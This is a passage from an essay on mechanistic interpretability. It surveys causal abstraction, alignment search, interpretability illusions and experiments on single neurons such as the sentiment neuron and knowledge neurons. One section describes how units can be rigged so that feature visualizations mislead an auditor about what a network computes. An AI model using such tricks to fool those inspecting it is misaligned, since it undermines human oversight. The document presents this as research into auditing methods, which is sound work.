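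| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears in an old machine, silicon circuits in a new one |

In *Vision* (1982), Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Understanding flight requires aerodynamics, which he said then lets us make sense of feathers and wings. He thought feathers were worth studying once one knew what they were for, though people often cite his comparison as an argument against research on single neurons.

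Researchers already have the whole implementation of a trained network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we know all the low-level causal facts about a model, because we have every weight. We still lack the algorithm. But we can't tell from Marr's levels whether research on neurons belongs to the implementation or the algorithm, because a neuron is a physical part of the design and may also be one of the algorithm's variables. If the algorithm's variables correspond to neurons, someone who studies neurons is studying both levels at once.

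He and colleagues hold that a full understanding needs all three levels, so they consider the system's own representations necessary but not sufficient. They also think researchers have neglected the computational level. Before looking for the circuit behind a model's lies, for example, one should define lying for a model and work out when it would happen. This is good advice, but one of their examples is weaker than it looks. They write that nobody could find the rule behind flocking, "steer to the average heading of your neighbors", by studying an individual bird. But each bird follows that rule, so one could find it by studying a single bird as it flies with others.

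### The square peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that a higher-level explanation can be better than a complete low-level one. In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), he imagined a board with two holes, a square one an inch across and a round one an inch in diameter. A peg 15/16 of an inch square goes through the square hole but not the round one, because it is rigid and its diagonal is about 1.33 inches. In principle, one could instead calculate the path of every particle in the peg and the board, but Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. It doesn't separate the relevant facts from countless irrelevant ones, and it applies only to this peg, whereas the geometrical explanation covers rigid pegs of any material.

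Jerry Fodor made a related point about whole sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, banknotes, shells or a signature on a cheque, and no useful physical description covers all of these and nothing else. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

Gurnee and colleagues could match few neurons between separately trained copies of GPT-2, so an explanation in terms of particular neurons will often be true of only one copy. A higher-level explanation, such as "the model works out which state a city is in and then that state's capital", could be true of every copy and of other companies' models, so it better explains why language models in general can answer such questions. But someone who wants to know why one model got one question wrong may need the details that the copies don't share.

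Multiple realisability also creates a problem for higher-level explanations. If several algorithms would produce the same behaviour, we can't tell from the behaviour which one a network uses, and the one that seems natural to us may be wrong. Mechanist philosophers therefore add a condition for explanation. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a system only if its variables correspond to the system's parts, activities or properties, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations. By this standard, a tide table doesn't explain the tides, even if it predicts them accurately.

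Craver also co-wrote *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* with Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues. On their account, a model may leave out or distort a great deal, as long as it is accurate about whatever its makers attribute to the system. For example, one can detect edges in a picture by subtracting a more blurred copy from a less blurred one, but the further claim that cells in the visual system perform this subtraction needs its own evidence.

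These two positions are closer than they sound. The peg is rigid and square, so Putnam's explanation meets the mechanists' condition without mentioning particles. Mechanists can accept explanations that use large parts and abstract properties, as long as the system has them. For a neural network, the practical problem is checking whether it has them.

### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction gives a formal answer. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every change to one of its variables has the same effect as the corresponding change inside the network. Let N be the network, A the algorithm, and τ a translation from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables. The definition requires that, for every input x and every change i to the network's internal state,

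τ(N run on x with change i) = A run on τ(x) with change τ(i).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with a network that adds three digits, a + b + c. Suppose we think it first computes S = a + b, stores S at some location inside the network, and then adds c. We can't confirm this from correct answers, because adding the digits in any order gives the same total.

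We run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations at the location where we think S is. Then we run it on 1, 2, 3, but overwrite that location with the recorded activations. This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. If the location holds S, the network now has 9 where it had 3, and should answer 9 + 3 = 12. It would normally answer 6 for 1, 2, 3 and 15 for 4, 5, 6, so 12 would be hard to explain unless the copied activations contained some partial sum.

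However, the 12 doesn't tell us which partial sum it was. Each digit of 4, 5, 6 is 3 more than its counterpart in 1, 2, 3, so replacing any two of them adds 6. A less regular second input separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Answer to 1, 2, 3 after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 4, 0, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 7 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
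| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |
| nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The abstraction is exact only if the prediction holds for all of these pairs and a similar test succeeds for the location that stores c. In practice, researchers try a sample and report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes this measure as a comparison of the algorithm's and the network's outputs after matching interventions.

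The last row of the table shows the advantage of a swap over a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. A probe might read a + b perfectly from a location that the network never uses again, but a swap there would leave the answer at 6.

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every" and "not". One, based on the language model BERT, was 88% accurate, and its internal states partly matched the logical algorithm the researchers had in mind. The other was 46% accurate and showed no such structure, so the method does not find the algorithm in every network.

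Partial matches are common, and they may mean that no single algorithm fits the network throughout. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the task of adding three numbers, this time with GPT-2, and compares five hypotheses about what each layer holds. One is that the layer holds the three numbers separately. Three others, one for each pair of numbers, are that it holds the sum of that pair and the remaining number. The fifth is that it already holds the total.

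### Finding the sum in a direction

The early versions of this method assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons. Suppose instead that the adding network stores S and c in two neurons, turned by 20 degrees:

neuron 1 = 0.94 S − 0.34 c

neuron 2 = 0.34 S + 0.94 c

It then calculates its answer as 0.60 × neuron 1 + 1.28 × neuron 2, which equals S + c. For the input 1, 2, 3, both S and c are 3, and the neurons' values are 1.79 and 3.85. For the input 4, 0, 9, S is 4, c is 9, and the neurons' values are 0.68 and 9.83. If we swap S from the second input into the first, the answer should be 4 + 3 = 7. Swapping neuron 1 gives 5.3, and swapping neuron 2 gives 13.7. Someone who tested only individual neurons would conclude that the network doesn't compute S.

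But the two neurons together encode S, because 0.94 × neuron 1 + 0.34 × neuron 2 = S. These weights define a direction in the space of the two neurons. The value along this direction is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. If we move the first input's activation one unit along it, the neurons become 2.73 and 4.19, and the answer is 7.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same 20-degree turn in a network that computes "p and q", and introduces distributed alignment search, a method for finding such directions. The network's weights stay fixed. The method starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, swaps one rotated coordinate between two inputs, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Then it compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts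 the rotation slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over many pairs of inputs. In our example, there is only one angle to learn, and every swap produces the predicted output only when the rotated coordinate is S or −S.

In larger networks, a variable may need several directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form. An invertible map divides a layer into one subspace for each variable and a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour being studied. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the search to the language model Alpaca and uses a method that learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

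Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Alignment search found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and every swap along these directions had the predicted effect. The search also got a perfect score on a language model that had to judge, for example, whether "dog" implies "mammal". But the apparent representation of that relation turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words. So a perfect score shows that one can control a variable from a certain place in the network, but not that the network has already computed the variable there.

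If this method is sound, it gives researchers a way to test whether neurons are a network's variables or only encode them.

### When the map does the work

Alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network and an algorithm can be any invertible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it performs.

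The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- every layer has a different state for every input
- every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's sequence of layers
- the network performs the task correctly

To see why these are enough, take a network that adds a, b and c by computing b + c first, and suppose we want to "find" S = a + b in it. Since each input has its own state, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table and label the state for 1, 2, 3 as "S = 3, c = 3". When we change the label to "S = 9, c = 3", the map has to convert it back into a state of the network, and it can use any unused state for which the network outputs 12. The test then succeeds because of the map, even though the network doesn't compute a + b.

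Similarly, Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that even a rock implements every finite computation if we may relabel its physical states freely. Sutter and colleagues show that even interventions don't rule this out for networks if the map is unrestricted.

They also show that such maps can be learned in practice. They gave language models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. A non-linear map achieved 100% accuracy on swaps in untrained models with random weights. It also worked for small trained models that had not learned the task.

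The most obvious remedy is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model improved, and it was near perfect only for the fully trained model. Another good reason to prefer simple maps is that a very powerful map may extract variables that the network itself can't use. Bricken and colleagues had a similar reason for avoiding stronger algorithms when looking for features.

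But restricting the allowed maps also assumes something about how networks store information. A researcher who allows only single neurons, or only rotations, has already taken a side in the dispute. In Sutter and colleagues' small networks, matching variables to neurons generally gave the worst scores and rotations did better, but non-linear maps did better still, so the score alone doesn't justify preferring directions. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but admit that they can't formally justify it.

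The other remedy is to test the map on new cases. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that weren't in their training data. A lookup table would fail in the same way, whereas a network that tracks the order of names should have a variable that works for any names. Such tests seem a more convincing safeguard than limiting the map, because they depend less on prior beliefs about how the network stores information. Several different algorithms could still pass them, though.

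### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Even a search restricted to directions can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

unit 1 = x, unit 2 = 0, unit 3 = x

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Only unit 3 contributes to the output. Unit 1 holds the input, but nothing downstream uses it. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

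We run the network on 1, which gives the hidden values 1, 0, 1. We then replace the component along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally with the component from a run on 5, where the hidden values are 5, 0, 5. This adds 2 to each of those units, so the hidden values become 3, 2, 1 and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap changes the output exactly as if this direction carried the input, although the direction does nothing when the network runs normally.

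Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Its general form is

misleading direction = (disconnected direction + dormant direction) / √2

The disconnected direction varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the dormant direction could affect the output but doesn't vary. The researchers expect such pairs to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on it. Alignment search found a direction that seemed to represent the position of a name, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. The researchers don't conclude that the method is useless, because they also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks.

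Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied Makelov and colleagues' check to unit 3, the obviously correct answer. The check removes whatever part of a direction has no effect on the output and repeats the swap. For unit 3, the output then rises from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the check would reject the true explanation too. Wu and colleagues also thought the method seemed to have found nothing in the disputed MLP layers, where swaps gave the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, in a model that got 91.6% of the original questions right.

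Wu and colleagues have a good case against the check and against the evidence from GPT-2, but the tiny network still demonstrates a real danger. Of units 1 and 2, one carries the input without affecting the output, and the other could affect the output but carries nothing. Unit 3 both carries the input and affects the output. This argument treats the units as real parts. We have no grounds for doing that in a purely linear network, which is close to Wu and colleagues' point about geometry. We have more reason to do it in an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Someone who looks for directions in such a layer may therefore need to know about its neurons to tell whether a direction is real.

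### Explanations waiting inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue most emphatically that understanding requires the system's own representations. They claim that a network can handle new data only because training has given it structure that captures regularities in the world. They see this structure as an implicit explanation of the network's outputs, which researchers should extract. They therefore want an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations at every layer. An explanation that predicted every output but used different steps would fail, so their standard is stricter than the faithfulness scores researchers usually report for circuits.

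They also adopt three conditions for calling a pattern of activity a representation of something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and changing the pattern must be able to make the model misrepresent the thing. Unit 1 in the copying network meets only the first condition. The Texas features in the Dallas example meet all three, since replacing them with California features made the model output "Sacramento".

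This view has a problem because an explanation's variables are not themselves activations. Matching them requires a translation between the two, and Sutter and colleagues have shown how much a translation can hide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers can't do without assumptions, such as the assumption in sparse autoencoders that features are sparse and linear. They also accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision someone needs and which concepts that person already has. The whole approach relies on what they call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's computation. If networks use many important concepts that no human could grasp, researchers could find the right variables and still not understand them.

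### Do learned features carry meaning one by one?

Some of this dispute is about meaning more than mechanism. According to holism about meaning, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. Learned features seem to fit a rival view, in which the meaning of "king" would be a combination of basic parts such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader".

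Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that holism still holds, because being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't make those features parts of its meaning. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could reuse many strips to rebuild other words, but we would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean.

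Grindrod then looks at the four features most active for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. They respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", contexts that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. The "grow" feature contributes most, so the features hardly define "growing" in simpler terms. Larger dictionaries may make the features even less simple, because an autoencoder can use fewer features at once by learning "red circle" and "blue square" instead of separate colours and shapes. Grindrod concludes that features are further items in the web of meanings, on a par with words. This requires features to be separate, countable items, and Grindrod relies on the intuition that no meaningful feature lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning".

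The argument works well against the idea that today's autoencoders have found the atoms of meaning. It gives weaker support to holism, since, as Grindrod notes, features could also have their meanings independently of each other. It barely weakens the mechanistic case for features, because a feature for "-ing" can be a cause of the model's next word without being part of what "growing" means.

### One right decomposition, or several?

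Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has a single correct set of parts. Biologists explain ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, but none of these is the one real level, and a part at one level is often a whole mechanism at the next. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best division will vary with the purpose. They therefore disagree with Sharkey and colleagues' talk of carving networks at their joints. Hendrycks and Hiscott call mechanistic research reductionist, but Williams and colleagues reject this charge because a mechanism can have large parts.

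A distinction from philosophy clears up some of the confusion. The word "feature" sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes means what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Two researchers could agree that a model represents the bridge and disagree about whether a neuron or a direction represents it. Tools that turn activations into sentences are mostly meant to describe content. Someone who needs only the content doesn't have to identify the vehicle, but will have a harder time checking that the model uses that content.

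Williams and colleagues' view is the most plausible of these, as long as nobody takes it to mean that all decompositions are equally good. One person might explain the adding network by its neurons and another by S and c, and both could be right. But if the swaps show that the network adds a and b first, anyone who says it adds b and c first is wrong, whatever their purpose.

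## What a selective neuron shows about a network

Of all the parts that might turn out to be a network's own variables, a single neuron is the easiest to examine, and a good example can be very persuasive. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron whose strongest activations all come from enthusiastic film reviews. It is tempting to conclude that this is where the network keeps track of praise. But that conclusion combines four claims, and each needs a different experiment:

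| Claim | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds to X | Measure its activation on new examples with and without X | The activations don't tell the two apart |
| It responds only to X | Sample inputs from its whole range of activation and from several kinds of data | Other things activate it too |
| The network uses it for X | Change its activation while the network runs | The network handles X as before |
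| The network represents X only there | Remove the neuron and look for X in the rest of the network | The rest still carries X |

The unused unit in Makelov and colleagues' copying network passes the first test but fails the third, and the "John" neuron in Llama passes the third but fails the second. Talking about "the" neuron for a concept implies that the network represents the concept in that neuron and nowhere else, though few people would say so outright.

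### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one character at a time, updating a state of 4,096 units. Its training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then trained a simple classifier to judge reviews from the network's final state, and noticed that one unit mattered far more than the others.

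There is strong evidence that this unit responds to sentiment. Its values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. The unit's value also rose and fell within a review as the tone changed.

It is unknown whether the unit responds only to sentiment. The researchers tested it on reviews labeled only as positive or negative, so a unit that also responded to recipes or legal contracts could have scored just as well.

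To see whether the network used the unit, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. With +1, the network produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and with −1 it produced complaints, though one of these began "Great little item." They printed samples but didn't count how often the method worked. The samples are convincing evidence that the unit can set the tone of a review, but weaker evidence of how much the network relies on it when its value isn't fixed at an extreme.

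A classifier that used all 4,096 units scored 92.88%, only 0.58 points more than the single unit. This small difference doesn't establish that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment, as Radford and colleagues took it to suggest. If other units stored the same information, adding them to the classifier wouldn't improve its score, and deleting the single unit wouldn't remove the information from the network.

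Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tried deleting it. They trained new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron and measured their accuracy on four sets of reviews:

| Reviews | All units | All except the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
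| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

The other units contain nearly all the information a classifier needs. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of these did better than the sentiment neuron alone. A single unit that performs nearly as well as 100 others combined is still very unusual, although they present the result as evidence against the neuron's importance.

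In their experiment, they removed the neuron from the data they gave to a new classifier, not from the running language model, so the result doesn't show that the network ignores the neuron. The model could depend heavily on it when generating text, even though a classifier trained afterwards can find the same information elsewhere.

They also found a reason to doubt that "sentiment" was the right label. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every text in the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. Adding the word once made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten words brought accuracy down to 50.30%. This test used the whole final state, not just the one neuron, but it suggests that the network was tracking the tone of the last few words more than the reviewer's overall verdict.

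In a transformer, the computation may be more spread out. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a sentiment direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small and several interpretable neurons that write to it. One activates on negative words after a contraction of "not", and another on words like "however" after something negative. These are only a few examples, but they show how a neuron-level and a direction-level explanation could both be correct for the same model.

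### Would any direction do?

An older objection is that a neuron's strongest examples may look meaningful even if the neuron is nothing special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated single neurons and those that most activated random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the neurons in a layer. In a network that read handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for a random direction also shared a detail, such as a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, which classifies photographs, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents.

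They judged this by eye, without counting anything. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned the question into a measurement. They used a large collection of images in which people had marked where objects, parts, materials, textures and colours appear. For each unit, they found the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the places marked for each concept:

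score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area. But it is well above chance, because two random areas that each covered 0.5% of the images would share only about 0.5% of their area.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation, like the 45-degree turn of two neurons, lost no information. When they rotated the layer gradually, the number fell gradually. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

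This is much better evidence than rows of pictures, but the two results are compatible. A trained network gives similar activations to similar images, so the images that score highest along almost any direction will have something in common, and people are good at spotting it. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a common theme among the top examples is weak evidence, but not that the choice of axes makes no difference.

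Theory also gives a reason to expect readable neurons under some conditions. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if the underlying variables in the data are sparse and activations can't be negative, individual neurons in the statistically best code line up with individual variables. Whether real data and training come close enough to these assumptions is an empirical question.

### One neuron, three meanings

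In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that examples from a single source can mislead us about what a neuron responds to. They took one number from BERT's final layer, which they called neuron 221, and found the sentences that activated it most. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of coats and briefcases.

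Each list would have supported a confident label. The researchers then had annotators look at sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 80% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 82% |
| Random | 14% |

The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space, where each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences within a region lie close together. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore come from a different cluster in each collection.

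Neurons did no better than random directions here, which seems to contradict Network Dissection, but the result is poor evidence against neurons as this report defines them. The "neurons" in this experiment are coordinates of the vector that BERT passes from layer to layer, not hidden units of an MLP layer, and that vector has no privileged basis. The experiment's practical lesson still applies to hidden units, because a researcher who uses only one collection of text can't tell a neuron's general role from its role in that collection.

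*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word are less prone to this problem. For each neuron, it uses top examples from at least two kinds of text, but it does not examine weaker activations. A label can also be too narrow. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, mentions a neuron thought to respond to horse racing. When researchers tested it on new sentences they had written, it responded to racing in general.

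### Does removing a selective neuron do damage?

Even a neuron with one clear meaning might do nothing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that respond most selectively are also the ones that image classifiers need most. For each unit, they found the class of images with the highest average activation and computed

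selectivity = (average for that class − average for all other classes) / (sum of the two averages).

A unit whose average activation is 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1. Researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

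Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods that focus on them "may be misleading". They noted that they had tested selectivity for whole classes like "cat", not for features like fur.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the finding but thought it relied on the wrong measure of damage. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. A loss of 50 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points, so anyone who looks only at the overall score will miss it.

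In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class when removed. Some of these drops must be luck, because the researchers picked the worst-hit of 365 classes for each unit. As a control, they removed random directions and picked the worst-hit class in the same way, and found that removing real units did more concentrated damage.

Perhaps their most impressive result is that a simple model could predict which class would be hurt most by removing a unit, based on the visual concepts the unit matched. The model was trained on three copies of the network and, on two others, picked the right class out of 365 38.67% of the time. What a unit responds to is therefore a useful guide to what the network uses it for, at least in this kind of network.

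The two groups mostly agree about the facts. Zhou and colleagues ran the better test of whether a network uses a neuron to recognise beds, because the relevant damage is to the network's accuracy on scenes with beds.

Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks don't need selective units and sometimes do better without them, and suggests that selective units may be a red herring. But a network trained with selective units could still rely on them, even if another network can learn to work without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity seems to matter in the first stages of learning.

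### Snow, trees and windows

Removing one unit can also understate its importance, because the removal may change nothing if another unit does the same job. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that such redundancy can make the results of these experiments misleading.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, therefore removed units in groups. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by how much each one's removal hurt the recognition of ski resorts. Only then did they look at what the top four detected, which was snow, mountains, houses and trees. They measured how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%:

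| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 barely affected overall accuracy on the 365 classes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other classes. The researchers ranked the units on one set of images and measured the damage on another. They didn't retrain the network, which would have allowed it to get the same information from other units, as Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers did. These results are good evidence that the network uses these units to recognise ski resorts, though it takes about 20 of them rather than a single "ski resort neuron".

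They also studied a network that generates images. They found the 20 units that best matched trees in pictures of churches and set them to zero. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The network filled the gaps with walls and windows, and the pictures still looked realistic. Turning on 20 "door" units added a door to a building but almost never to a tree or the sky, so the units' effect depends on the rest of the picture.

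Nearly half of the tree area remained without those 20 units, so they can't be the only source of trees. Another network, which generates pictures of kitchens, had a unit for windows. Its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network often drew large windows without it.

The effects of removing units also don't always simply add together. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives an example from a language model that classifies emotions. Intervening on one neuron changed the model's classification of a sentence about a horror podcast, but intervening on that neuron and two others at once did not. Whether a network uses a neuron can therefore depend on the state of the other neurons.

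### Pictures that a network never sees

Feature visualization's optimised images have weaknesses that photographs don't. If a neuron responds to several things, its optimised image can blend them. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows an image that seems to be part yellow dog and part bathtub.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such images can be completely wrong about how a neuron treats photographs. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image shows a doughnut. The trick needs a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image. With F for the activation of a feather unit, D for that of a doughnut unit, and k for a very large number, one can write the deceptive unit as

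A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image. One term is therefore always zero, and A equals F for photographs and D for artificial images. Every step of the optimisation produces an artificial image, so it finds only doughnuts. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of a standard classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same optimised image without changing the network's accuracy.

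These networks had been tampered with, which matters mostly when an auditor has to inspect a model that someone else built. Geirhos and colleagues also compared how an unmodified classifier processes photographs of a class and the optimised image for that class. They put similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for an optimised image of a cat therefore resembled those for a photograph of a cat no more than the activations for a photograph of a pizza did.

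They also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points generally isn't enough to predict its value elsewhere, even if the function is known to be, for example, made of flat pieces. This is a worst-case result, and it applies to any method that uses only extremes, including listing the photographs that most activate a neuron. They advise using optimised images to form hypotheses and other methods to test them, which is roughly how researchers studied curve detectors.

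### Knowledge neurons

The claim that a language model stores a fact in particular neurons has attracted both enthusiasm and criticism. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and looked for the MLP neurons responsible for the right answer. With a for a neuron's normal activation and P for the probability of the right answer, they scored each neuron by

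score = a × (average slope of P as the activation goes from 0 to a).

Multiplying the average slope by the distance gives the total change, so this score equals the probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with it at zero. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact.

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting these to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The fall is partly expected, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Setting the neurons with the highest activations to zero is a more informative comparison. It reduced the probability by only 1.5%, so strong activation is a poor sign that a neuron matters for the answer.

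The neurons' average activation on new text from the web was 0.485 when the text mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer hidden, and about zero when it mentioned only the first half. Facts of different kinds shared almost no neurons. So these neurons respond to something fairly specific, and BERT uses them.

These results don't show that a fact is stored in four neurons. The researchers adjusted their threshold until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so the small number is partly a result of that choice. A 29% reduction would also lower a correct answer's probability from 60% to about 43%, and it may still be the model's most likely answer.

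Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. It found one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those", as readily as it had found neurons for facts. Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model predicted. They also report that the search picks up superficial cues, such as which words often occur together.

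Niu and colleagues then examined a related method that changes a model's MLP weights to rewrite a fact. A model that has learned that the capital of Canada is Rome should also output that Rome is the capital of Canada, and one that has learned that dentists treat toothache should also output that they treat tooth pain. The edits often failed tests like these. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

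The grammar result is less damaging than suggested, because a model could easily have neurons for both grammar and facts. The failed edits are a stronger objection, although they concern a method that edits weights rather than the original knowledge neurons. The evidence does support the claim that certain neurons make BERT more likely to write "Dublin" in sentences about Ireland's capital. The experiments test whether the network uses these neurons, but much of the argument is about what the neurons represent.

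### A thousand showpieces

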